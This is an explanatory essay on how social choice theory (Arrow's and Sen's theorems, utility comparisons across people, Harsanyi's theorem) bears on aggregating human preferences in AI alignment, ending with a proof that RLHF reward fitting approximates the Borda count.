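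This power then extends to other pairs. Suppose the first part prevailed on A over C. Let its members rank A above C and C above B, while everyone else ranks C above both A and B. The collective ranking has A above C for the reason just given, and C above B by unanimity. The collective ranking therefore has A above B, no matter how the others rank those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the first part is decisive by itself. The same reasoning applies if the second part prevailed. We can therefore keep splitting decisive groups until one person is left, and that person is a dictator.

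The profile behind this argument is again the Condorcet cycle, with groups in place of persons. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) make the connection exact in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* by proving that any rule meeting all the other conditions must sometimes produce a cycle through every option, which gives no information about which is best.

### What the theorem leaves open

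Collective choice is still possible under Arrow's theorem, and some rules are better than others. Rules differ in which condition they violate, how often, and how much that matters. Dictatorship and the Borda count violate different conditions, but hardly anyone would think them equally bad. Arrow described the conditions as "value judgments", so a designer may reasonably decide that one matters less than the others.

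The conflict disappears when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only rule that treats all people alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the right direction when someone changes their mind (Maskin 2024, *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*).

Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick only a winner, so it does not help much that a chatbot needs just one response rather than a full ranking. One could also require the collective preference to be consistent only where it ranks one option strictly above another. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the additional rules this allows give each member of some fixed group a veto.

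Asking people for more than a ranking helps more. If they grade each response as good, acceptable or poor, a rule can order the responses by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this rule meets versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies if people can have very different thresholds for giving the same grade. Grading therefore avoids the problem only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good", and rankings contain no information about that.

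### Rights against unanimity

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen found a different conflict, which requires neither independence nor a full collective ranking. He starts from the idea that some matters are a person's own business. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most of your neighbors prefer white. Sen requires only that at least two people each have one pair of options on which their own preference decides. He proves that no rule can guarantee even this much liberty for every profile and also respect unanimous preferences.

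In his example, two men, Prude and Lewd, disagree about *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. There is one copy, so either Prude reads it, Lewd does, or nobody does.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most enjoy seeing Prude made to read it. If Lewd may decide whether he himself reads the book, then "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". If Prude has the same right, then "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". Together these rights put "Lewd reads it" first, even though both men would rather have Prude read it.

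The conflict arises because each man cares what the other reads. A designer could leave out such preferences and count only what people want for themselves. Lewd would then read the book and Prude would not. Knowing exactly what both men want does not settle whether to leave those preferences out, though many people would find it sensible to do so. A chatbot's designer faces the same choice when some people object to what it writes for others.

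### Mishra's case for narrower alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies both theorems to RLHF, treating the raters as voters and the model's outputs as candidates. He assumes the raters represent the population of users, so his argument does not depend on companies hiring unrepresentative raters.

He concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a system by RLHF while treating every rater equally. Two companies whose raters have consistent preferences might therefore combine those preferences by different rules and build systems that behave differently. He recommends that developers publish their rule in the model card, a document that describes how a model was made and tested. It would be simpler still if all developers adopted the same rule, but he admits it is not obvious how they would agree on one.

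Mishra concludes from Sen's theorem that RLHF cannot democratically respect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater. For example, a student might want a classroom chatbot never to use language she considers racist, and other users might have their own demands. Mishra infers that AI aligned with everyone's intentions is impossible, and that any system built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. He favors building multiple systems, each aligned with a specific group or task, and giving smaller developers incentives to build them.

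The 100-person example is enough to justify publishing the rule, but Mishra's other conclusions are stronger than the theorems support. Several rules, including plurality and the Borda count, treat all raters equally, though by Arrow's theorem they must violate some other condition. Sen's theorem guarantees a clash for some profiles, but it doesn't imply that every system will fail every user.

Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem contains no conflict between individual rights and shared preferences. Two raters rank three statements about a political party, one in the order 3, 1, 2 and the other in the order 2, 3, 1. The rights he assigns put statement 3 above 1 and statement 2 above 3. The ranking 2, 3, 1 satisfies both rights and the raters' only shared preference, 3 over 1.

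Narrower groups would probably reduce conflict, but they would still need a rule for combining rankings, since three people are enough for a majority cycle. Somebody would also have to draw the boundaries between groups and decide what happens when a system built for one group affects another.

The economist Anton Korinek and his coauthor Avital Balwit think AI can be aligned with society as a whole despite Arrow's theorem. As Reddy summarizes their position in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, AI systems should follow the preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding loss of life, and fall back on fundamental rights where society genuinely disagrees. This works well in easy cases. But in the 100-person example, there is no broad consensus, because the largest majority on any pair of responses is 65 percent. The choice would have to rest on rights, and Reddy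 points out that respecting several people's rights can itself conflict with unanimity, as Sen showed.

### Does Arrow's theorem matter once the preferences are known?

Arrow wanted a rule that could handle every combination of rankings because designers usually choose a rule before they know what people want. But a system that already knows everyone's rankings might seem to need a rule for those rankings alone. The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson took a similar view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that Arrow's theorem does not limit their approach.

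But this removes a constraint on the designer without determining which option should win. The 100-person example is a single, fully known profile, and it has three defensible winners. A chatbot also faces a new profile with each kind of request, and a developer who ruled on each one separately could not show users that the rulings were consistent.

### Preferences with more structure

Real preferences are less varied than Arrow's theorem allows for. They are often *single-peaked*, which means the options lie along one line, and each person has a favorite and likes other options less the farther they are from it in either direction. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along the same line, pairwise majority voting never produces a cycle. The winner is the favorite of the median person, who has as many people on one side as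 on the other. In these cases, majority voting can meet all of Arrow's remaining conditions.

Single-peaked preferences remove the impossibility, but someone still has to choose a rule. The 100 people's preferences are single-peaked when the options are ordered from answering in full (A) through a partial answer (B) to declining (C). B is the median person's favorite, but plurality selects A and instant runoff selects C. Black's result gives a designer a good reason to prefer majority voting, which narrows the choice for anyone who accepts that reason.

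It also applies only when everyone judges the options by the same attribute. That is plausible for how cautious a chatbot should be, but less so for the request about polygyny in Senegal, where some people cared about religious context and others about the effects on women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites empirical evidence that discussion can sometimes bring preferences closer to a single line.

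Even without such structure, cycles seem to be rare in political elections. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and all but two had a Condorcet winner. So did all 328 Australian elections in its data. The share was only 73.62 percent in 22,309 polls that people set up on a free voting website. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider mix that includes sports results and city rankings. In 86 percent of its elections, one option beat every other, and in another 8 percent, at least one option never lost. For the city rankings, the figures were 37 and 28 percent, leaving about a third with neither.

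Chatbot responses may be more like the city rankings than like an election for mayor, because people judge them by many criteria and a model can generate any number of them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, under a probabilistic model of preferences with at least three raters, the chance of a cycle somewhere among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

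That result is less alarming than it sounds, because a cycle among three poor responses does no harm if a fourth response beats them all, and because the calculation depends on assumptions about how raters' rankings arise. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) shows that the likelihood of avoiding cycles in a large group depends on the range of distributions from which people's rankings may come. Cycles may therefore be common or rare for chatbot responses, and finding out would require data on complete rankings of many responses. Even if there were no cycles, the rules could still disagree, as they do in the 100-person example.

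### Is independence too strong?

Most attempts to escape Arrow's theorem weaken independence, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as the general lesson of the literature for rules based on rankings. The usual argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers. In the 100-person example, C is a spoiler for B under plurality. Without C, the 35 people who want the chatbot to decline would choose B, and B would beat A by 55 to 45.

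Maskin argues that independence goes further than this purpose requires, because it also prevents a rule from using evidence about how strongly people feel. Suppose 55 people rank B first, A second and C third, while 45 rank A first, C second and B third. The 45 place C between A and B, which suggests that they see a large gap between A and B. Maskin shows that this inference is correct on average for an observer who has no other information to tell the options apart. Under the Borda count, A wins by 145 points to 110. If the 45 instead ranked B second, B would win by 155 to 145.

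Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, under which the collective order of two options may depend only on how each person ranks them and how many other options each person places between them. This still rules out plurality and instant runoff. He then proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this condition and some milder ones, such as treating people alike, treating options alike and working for every possible combination of individual rankings.

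This objection comes closest to removing the choice of rule. A designer who accepts all of Maskin's conditions is left with only the Borda count, but accepting them is a substantial decision. Under the Borda count, as Maskin notes, one person who ranks A two places above B exactly cancels two people who rank B one place above A. The rankings don't show that the three people's feelings balance. A system that could measure the strength of people's preferences directly would also have less need to infer it from rankings.

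Under the Borda count, the winner also depends on which options are listed. In Maskin's example, B would beat A by 55 to 45 if C were not on the list. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, makes A the winner. An election has rules for who may stand, but the options for a chatbot may be whatever responses a developer's model happened to generate.

Other ways of weakening independence lead to other rules. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a condition called Coherent IIA. Together with five widely accepted conditions, it singles out a rule called Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest majority in each cycle. Split Cycle and the Borda count have each been proved to be the only rule that meets a particular list of reasonable-looking conditions, yet from the same complete rankings in the earlier 23-person election, Split Cycle selects B and the Borda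 count selects C.

Maskin's result also depends on its exact assumptions. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies other rules that satisfy Maskin's weaker version of independence. Maskin's proof treats the population as a continuum, and *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) needs an additional condition to extend it to a finite number of people. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) identifies another solution, which is to let the collective preference between two options vary with the list on which they appear.

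The Borda count's best-known weakness is that people can manipulate it by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last. Some theorists defend independence of irrelevant alternatives for this reason. Their defense is much weaker if a system knows people's true rankings, because misreporting them would then achieve nothing. Accurate prediction would therefore make the Borda count more attractive, but it wouldn't show that it is the right rule.

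### Would an approximate rule be enough?

A designer might reply that no rule has to be perfect. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* supports this. When one option beat all the others, every voting rule in the study selected it at least 88 percent of the time overall, although the Borda count did so only 77 percent of the time on some motor-racing data. So for many requests, several rules would give the same response, and a developer could use any of them without much worry.

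Halpern and Micha (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that classical social choice theory analyzes only the collective decision, while alignment depends on how the trained system behaves. A flaw in how an aggregation rule ranks a few sample responses might disappear during training, or training might spread it to requests that no rater saw.

If an approximate rule is good enough, choosing between rules is less urgent where they mostly agree. The remaining disagreements tend to occur where people are divided, and deciding whether a rule is good enough in those cases requires a measure of success. For the 100 people, plurality does best if we count how many get their first choice (45) and worst if we count how many get their last choice (55).

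## Would knowing how strongly each person feels fix the weights?

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, which leave out how much people care. A capable AI might also know how much each person cares. It could then choose the response that does people the most good in total, which would seem to leave a designer nothing to decide. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way around Arrow's theorem is to use richer information about well-being, including comparisons between people.

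In the earlier 100-person example, a chatbot could answer a risky request in full (A), leave out the most dangerous details (B) or decline (C). Suppose the same people have these utilities:

| People | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total for all 100 | 45 | 40.5 | 53 |
| Lowest for anyone | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

C has the highest total. B would beat either alternative in a pairwise vote but has the lowest total, because the 45 and the 35 both gain little from a compromise. A rule that maximizes the lowest utility still picks B, because it is the only response that gives everyone more than zero utility.

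Doubling the utilities of the 45, to 2, 0.6 and 0, doesn't change anyone's preferences. But it raises the total for A to 90, against 54 for B and 53 for C, so A wins.

### Why the scale is arbitrary

Economists usually derive utilities from choices that involve risk, using a method from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A single choice between two responses shows only which one a person prefers, but choices between gambles also show the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. Someone in the group of 45 is indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a gamble with a 30 percent chance of A and a 70 percent chance of C. The utilities 1, 0.3 and 0 for A, B and C represent this, because 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. But 2, 0.6 and 0 work equally well, and so do 11, 4 and 1. In general, if a function u describes a person's choices, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Even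 an AI that predicted every choice this person would make, including choices between gambles, would have no reason to assign A a utility of 1 rather than 2.

The total depends on the unit, a, and the lowest utility depends on the zero point, b. Adding 0.5 to each of the 45's utilities makes the lowest utility 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C, so C wins under that rule. Multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them removes the problem of units, since doubling one person's numbers doubles the product for every response. But the product also depends on the zero point. With the utilities in the table, only B has a product above zero, but adding 1 to everyone's utilities gives C the largest product.

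The doubled numbers could also mean that the 45 really have come to care twice as much as before. Nebel's *Ethics without numbers* replaces utilities with the properties they are supposed to represent, so that a change of unit no longer looks like a change in anyone's well-being. This removes the ambiguity, but one would still need to know how much well-being one person has compared with another.

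### What a rule is allowed to know

Social choice theorists deal with arbitrary units by specifying which facts about utilities a rule may use. If two sets of numbers contain the same permitted facts, the rule must give the same result for both. Sen developed this approach in 1970, and his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), explains how it brings comparisons between people into Arrow's framework. The table below follows the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* and adds which of the three responses wins when the original utilities are taken at face value.

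| What the numbers show | Changes that must not affect the result | A rule this allows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's order of the options | Any change that keeps each person's order | None that meets Arrow's conditions | |
| How one person's gaps compare with each other | A new unit and zero point for each person separately | None that meets Arrow's conditions | |
| Who is better off than whom | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Highest minimum | B |
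| Who gains more than whom | One new unit for everyone, a new zero point for each person | Highest total | C |
| Levels, gains and a true zero | One new unit for everyone | Highest total of square roots | B |

Perfect knowledge of each person's choices, including choices between gambles, belongs in the second row. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility holds there as it does for rankings, so knowing how strongly a person feels about one response relative to another does not help. A rule needs comparisons *between* people, though fairly modest ones are enough. The highest-minimum rule, for example, requires knowing only who would be better off than whom, not the size of anyone's gains.

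The natural reply to Arrow therefore claims both that an AI could learn how strongly each person prefers one option to another and that these strengths can be put on a common scale. Learning them from each person's behavior is a prediction task like any other, but putting them on a common scale requires something other than prediction.

### Giving everyone the same scale

A common scale can be set by convention. Equal-range normalization, for example, scores each person's favorite option 1 and least favorite 0. The utilities in the first table already have this form, so the method picks C. It looks neutral because the distance between best and worst is the same for everyone.

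But, as with the Borda count, the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the developer's model generates a fourth response, D, that answers in full and adds tips on avoiding detection. The 45 dislike D as much as a refusal, and the 20 dislike it as much as A. The 35 consider it as far below A as A is below C. Nobody likes D best, but it doubles the range of the 35, so rescaling halves the gaps between their scores for the other three responses and reduces their influence. Their scores become 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. The totals become 62.5 for A, 54.5 for B and 53 for C, so A wins.

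*Equal-variance* normalization rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same spread around their own average, a measure that depends on every option, not just the extremes. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends it as the method that most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". The method selects C from the original three responses and also switches to A when D is added.

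The two methods can disagree. Suppose there are ten responses. Four people like only the first and are indifferent among the rest. Five people like five of the others equally and dislike everything else. With equal ranges, any of those five responses beats the first by 5 to 4. With equal variances, the first wins by 13.3 to 10, because liking only one response out of ten produces a smaller standard deviation (0.3 instead of 0.5), so the method scales those preferences up more. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes another method, which equalizes the distance between each person's best option and their average. In the three-response example, it gives each of the 20 about 64 percent more weight than each of the 35.

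The arguments for and against each method are about what equal influence means. All of these methods also treat a person who hardly cares the same as one whose life depends on the outcome, if their utilities have the same shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related objection by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. If everyone counts as equally well off when they get what they most want, then a modest person who gets cheap food counts as equally well off as someone who is satisfied only by caviar and gets it, which may not be fair to the modest person.

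### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to justify adding utilities. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, it is the usual technical argument for aligning AI with people's combined preferences. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people and for lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. It has three assumptions:

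- *Individual rationality.* Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind can represent it.
- *Collective rationality.* The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
- *Unanimity.* If a lottery is at least as good for everyone as another, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

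It follows that the overall utility of an outcome x is a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, unanimity makes them equally good overall, so a lottery's overall utility depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two, and by collective rationality the overall utility is also an average. The overall utility must therefore be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant, because only a function of that form preserves averages.

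The theorem requires the weights to be positive but does not fix their sizes. With equal weights and the original utilities, C wins. If each of the 45 gets over about 1.18 times the weight of anyone else, A wins. If each of the 20 gets over 7.25 times the weight of anyone else, B wins. All three results satisfy all the theorem's assumptions. Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that he established only a weighted form of utilitarianism.

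Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer who had an equal chance of becoming any member of the group and would choose the option with the highest expected utility. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people choosing in similar ignorance would instead protect the worst-off position. Even if Harsanyi is right about the observer, "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for each person's utilities. Equal weights select C if the 45 have utilities of 1, 0.3 and 0, but A if they have 2, 0.6 and 0.

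*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) also notes that the same overall ranking may be compatible with several sets of weights. This ambiguity disappears if, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent and that person is not. The 100-person example fails this condition because each person shares their exact preferences with at least 19 others. Meeting the condition still does not answer Sen's objection that the weights cannot be determined independently of the utility functions. A larger weight and a larger unit of utility have the same effect, so we cannot tell from the overall ranking which of them is responsible.

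Sen and the economist John Weymark also deny that the theorem is about well-being. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices between gambles, and someone may gamble boldly without gaining more from winning. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen called the result "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept his critique without examining it further, so its popularity is not much evidence that it is right. Greaves replies that Harsanyi could not have confused well-being with another quantity, because before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer precisely enough to any one quantity. If she is right, a designer may reasonably use a person's choices between gambles to measure differences in that person's well-being. But those choices don't show how one person's differences compare with another's.

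### Fairness and mistaken beliefs

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumption that expected utility theory applies to the overall ranking. Suppose two people need the only dose of a medicine, and giving it to either would be equally good. The theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to the first person, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can count a fair procedure as part of the outcome, but must then decide which procedures are fair and how much weight fairness should get.

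The unanimity assumption also conflicts with caring about equality for its own sake. Suppose one coin toss decides which of two people gets a benefit, and another decides whether both get it or neither does. Each person has an even chance of the benefit either way, so both are indifferent, and the assumption implies that the two tosses are equally good. Someone who values equality would prefer the second toss because it always gives both people the same result.

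Unanimity looks even weaker when people believe different things. Two people might both want to fight a duel because each is 90 percent sure of winning. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the duel. They agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds. If their expected utilities are calculated from the true odds, whatever those are, they sum to −4. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs. The economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, whom Greaves cites, argue that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference.

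A more capable AI could help a lot, since it might estimate the true odds and tell both duelists. If they still disagreed with it, the designer would have to choose between following their actual preferences and the ones they would have if they believed the AI.

### Are comparisons between people facts?

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins persuaded much of his profession that even a better science of the mind could not provide the missing scale. He held that nobody can see into another mind and that "no common denominator of feelings is possible". Arrow agreed, writing in 1951 that comparing the utilities of different people "has no meaning".

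Sen thinks this goes too far even if utility is a mental state. He cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could hardly understand other people's minds without comparing them with our own. Some comparisons are also easy. Nero's pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined suffering of the other Romans, and we can accept this without an exact scale for everyone's feelings. Sen calls this *partial comparability* and says a limited amount is often enough to make a decision.

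Rough comparisons settle lopsided cases like Nero's but often leave close ones open. In the 100-person example, C has the highest total as long as no person's unit is more than about 18 percent larger than another's, so someone who could establish that would not need more precise measurements. But if the evidence allowed one person's unit to be twice another's, either A or C could have the highest total.

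Better instruments could narrow the range of weights. If pleasure and distress turned out to have the same physical basis in everyone, an AI that understood it might compare them across people about as well as doctors compare blood pressure. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out. It would be real progress due to greater AI capability, and it would provide the test of such comparisons that Robbins said was missing.

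Knowing how strongly each person feels would not show that a collective decision should compare pleasure and distress. Sen, like Gabriel, worries about people who have learned to expect little. An accurate measure of their feelings might show little distress even though they are deprived. He prefers to compare people's *capabilities*, their real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value. Others compare income, consumption, living conditions or answers to questionnaires. Once someone has chosen a measure, how people score on it is a factual matter, but different measures can rank the same two people differently.

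On the opposing view, comparisons between people express value judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that we can sometimes compare, as when one person finds a mask inconvenient and another risks severe illness. But they hold that any such comparison needs a moral justification, and that utility theory cannot supply one. If they are right, different people may make different comparisons, and combining their judgments is, as Sen observes, itself a social choice problem.

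Even if science discovers how intensely two people feel, someone must still argue that intensity should determine how much each person counts.

### What full comparability would leave open

Suppose that argument succeeds and the utilities in the first table are correct on a shared scale. C still has the highest total utility, and B still has the highest utility for the worst-off person.

A theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how much this narrows the choice. It assumes that levels and gains of utility can both be compared across people, but that utility has no true zero. It also assumes a slightly stronger form of Arrow's conditions and equal treatment of people. Finally, it requires that a person who will be best off anyway does not always get their way, and that people who are indifferent among all the options do not affect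 the result. Only two kinds of rule meet these conditions. One ranks options by total utility. The other, called *leximin*, compares options by how well off the worst-off person is, then the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. The two kinds of rule give different answers in the case of the 100 people.

Each rule has a drawback. Sen notes that maximizing the total would give less income to a disabled person who gets less enjoyment from it. Leximin would let a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweigh large losses to everyone else. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when both levels and gains are comparable, the available rules cannot account for a range of distributional concerns.

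If utility also has a true zero, intermediate rules become possible. *Prioritarian* rules add up utilities after applying a function that gives more weight to gains for worse-off people, such as raising each utility to a power r between 0 and 1. With r = 0.5, the square root, B wins with 60.3, ahead of C with 54.0 and A with 45. With r = 0.8, C wins. The winner changes at about r = 0.63, and no fact about the 100 people determines whether r should be above or below that.

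In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) build a similar choice into a model of an AI that makes public decisions. They define an aligned agent as one that always maximizes expected social welfare over time, and they calculate welfare using a formula with an adjustable exponent, q. The formula returns the lowest utility in society at one extreme of q, the average at q = 1, and the highest utility at the other extreme. They prove that a nearly aligned policy exists for any finite q, provided the agent can predict the effects of its actions accurately enough.

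Someone must also decide whose utilities to include. Suppose the 20 never use the chatbot but could suffer from what it helps others do. If only users count, A wins with 45, against 35 for C and 20.5 for B. The problem is harder for decisions that affect who will exist. Adding up welfare may then favor a huge population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, much happier one. One proposal avoids this by counting only the welfare each person has above some critical level, but somebody has to choose that level.

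Which preferences should count is a separate question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three kinds. *Welfare preferences* concern only a person's own good. *All-things-considered preferences* also include moral and social concerns. *Elicited preferences* are the answers a training method collects, which may reflect either of the other kinds or neither. For instance, raters judging whether a chatbot's output is harmful apply a standard someone gave them rather than report what would be good for themselves.

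Suppose the utilities of the 45 describe what they would personally enjoy. Now suppose they are asked which response would be best for everyone, and 30 of them put B first, with utilities of 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If nobody else's answers change, the totals become 30 for A, 61.5 for B and 53 for C, so B wins. An AI could predict both sets of answers perfectly, but that would not determine which set to use.

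Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Most say yes, and adding up their answers makes sense if the aim is their immediate enjoyment, but giving copyright holders a veto may be better if the aim is to do what is right overall. For judgments of harm, they suggest favoring the raters whom the harm would affect most, as jury learning allows, or even following only the person who objects most strongly. These rules may be fairer, and the people most affected may know more about the harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against treating any such rule as the moral goal itself, since a rule is only a means to whatever we think is right.

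Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more broadly that AI should not aim at aggregate preferences at all. They propose that people negotiate standards for each role that AI systems fill, so that an assistant avoids harmful language and a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. They expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on one scale for comparing everybody's preferences. This is plausible, and negotiation would spare designers from assigning a weight to each person. But the result of a negotiation depends on what each side gets if talks fail, and people with little to lose can hold out for more. They leave open whether the standards need only make everyone better off than they would be at a fair starting position, or must also be ones that nobody could reasonably reject.

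## Which aggregation rule does ordinary training on human feedback already apply?

Training a chatbot by RLHF fits a single reward model to the preferences of raters who disagree, so it combines those preferences even if developers never negotiate standards or choose a social welfare function. Under simplifying assumptions, it combines them using the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

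Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content. The reward model receives the response but not the rater's income, so it learns to score this information low, and the chatbot gives less of it to everyone, including the students who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater applied. In one of Anthropic's datasets, raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A single reward model fitted to both has to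 trade off the two criteria, and the balance depends partly on the number of comparisons of each kind.

If raters disagreed only because of noise, as this way of fitting assumes, their judgments would scatter around one value. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that repeated human judgments in two preference datasets often form separate clusters or opposite poles.

### From comparisons to scores

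The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If responses y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), the model predicts that a rater prefers y with probability

σ( r(y) − r(z) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss that adds up one term for each recorded comparison:

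L(r) = Σ log( 1 + e^(−( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )) )

Here y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. Each term is small when the chosen response has a much higher score, and minimizing the sum makes the recorded choices as likely as possible.

If 70 out of 100 people prefer y to z and there are no other responses, the loss is lowest when y's score exceeds z's by log(70/30), or about 0.85. The model then correctly predicts that y is chosen 70 percent of the time. It would fit the same scores if each of the 100 people chose y 70 percent of the time. With three or more responses, the model usually can't match every split, because there are more pairs than independent score differences.

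### The Borda theorem

Suppose there are n responses, raters compare every pair equally often, and P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. The *Borda score* of y is the average of P(y ≻ z) over all other responses z. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if each response can have any score, the scores that minimize the loss rank the responses by Borda score. Halpern and Micha give a short proof, which for this case is as follows.

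Raising r(y) slightly changes the average loss at a rate proportional to

Σ [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y ≻ z) ]

where the sum runs over every response z other than y. At the minimum this rate is zero for every response, so

Σ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ P(y ≻ z) = (n − 1) × Borda(y)

In other words, the model's average predicted win rate for each response equals its actual one. Adding ½, the value of σ( r(y) − r(y) ), to both sides of the equation turns the left side into f( r(y) ), where f(t) is the sum of σ( t − r(z) ) over all n responses. Since f is the same for every response and always increases with t, one response has a higher score r than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

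Halpern and Micha trace the equation in the middle of the proof to a 1929 paper by Zermelo. Zermelo assumed that the data followed the Bradley–Terry model, but the proof above does not need that assumption.

In the earlier 100-person example, people ranked three ways to handle a risky request: answering in full (A), leaving out the most dangerous details (B) and declining (C). B's Borda score is 0.60, the average of its win rates against the other two options (0.55 and 0.65). A and C both score 0.45. The fitted reward therefore ranks B first, about 0.41 above A and C, which tie.

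| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 55% | 60% |
| B over C | 65% | 60% |
| C over A | 55% | 50% |

The model matches each response's average win rate but mispredicts every individual comparison. It also fails to capture the majority preference for C over A.

The theorem is idealized, because real datasets cover few of the possible comparisons and a real reward model can't set the score of one response independently of the others. The loss may also have no minimum. For example, if everyone prefers one response to all the rest, raising its score always reduces the loss. Adding a small penalty on large scores solves that problem, and the ranking still follows the Borda scores.

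With enough data and a flexible enough model, training would therefore approach the Borda count. General progress should bring reward models closer to this rule, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to other rules.

### What the rule favors

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a color:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
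| 3 | Blue | Red | Green |
| 2 | Red | Green | Blue |

Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2. A reward fitted to these preferences puts red first, although three of the five people like blue best. Blue beats red by 3 to 2, but red gets more points overall because all five people prefer it to green, while only three prefer blue to green.

Halpern and Micha explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptance more than strong support in any one comparison, and that critics think this gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that chatbots may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the training loss, not only because of explicit safety training. This is plausible, but separating the two causes would take an experiment.

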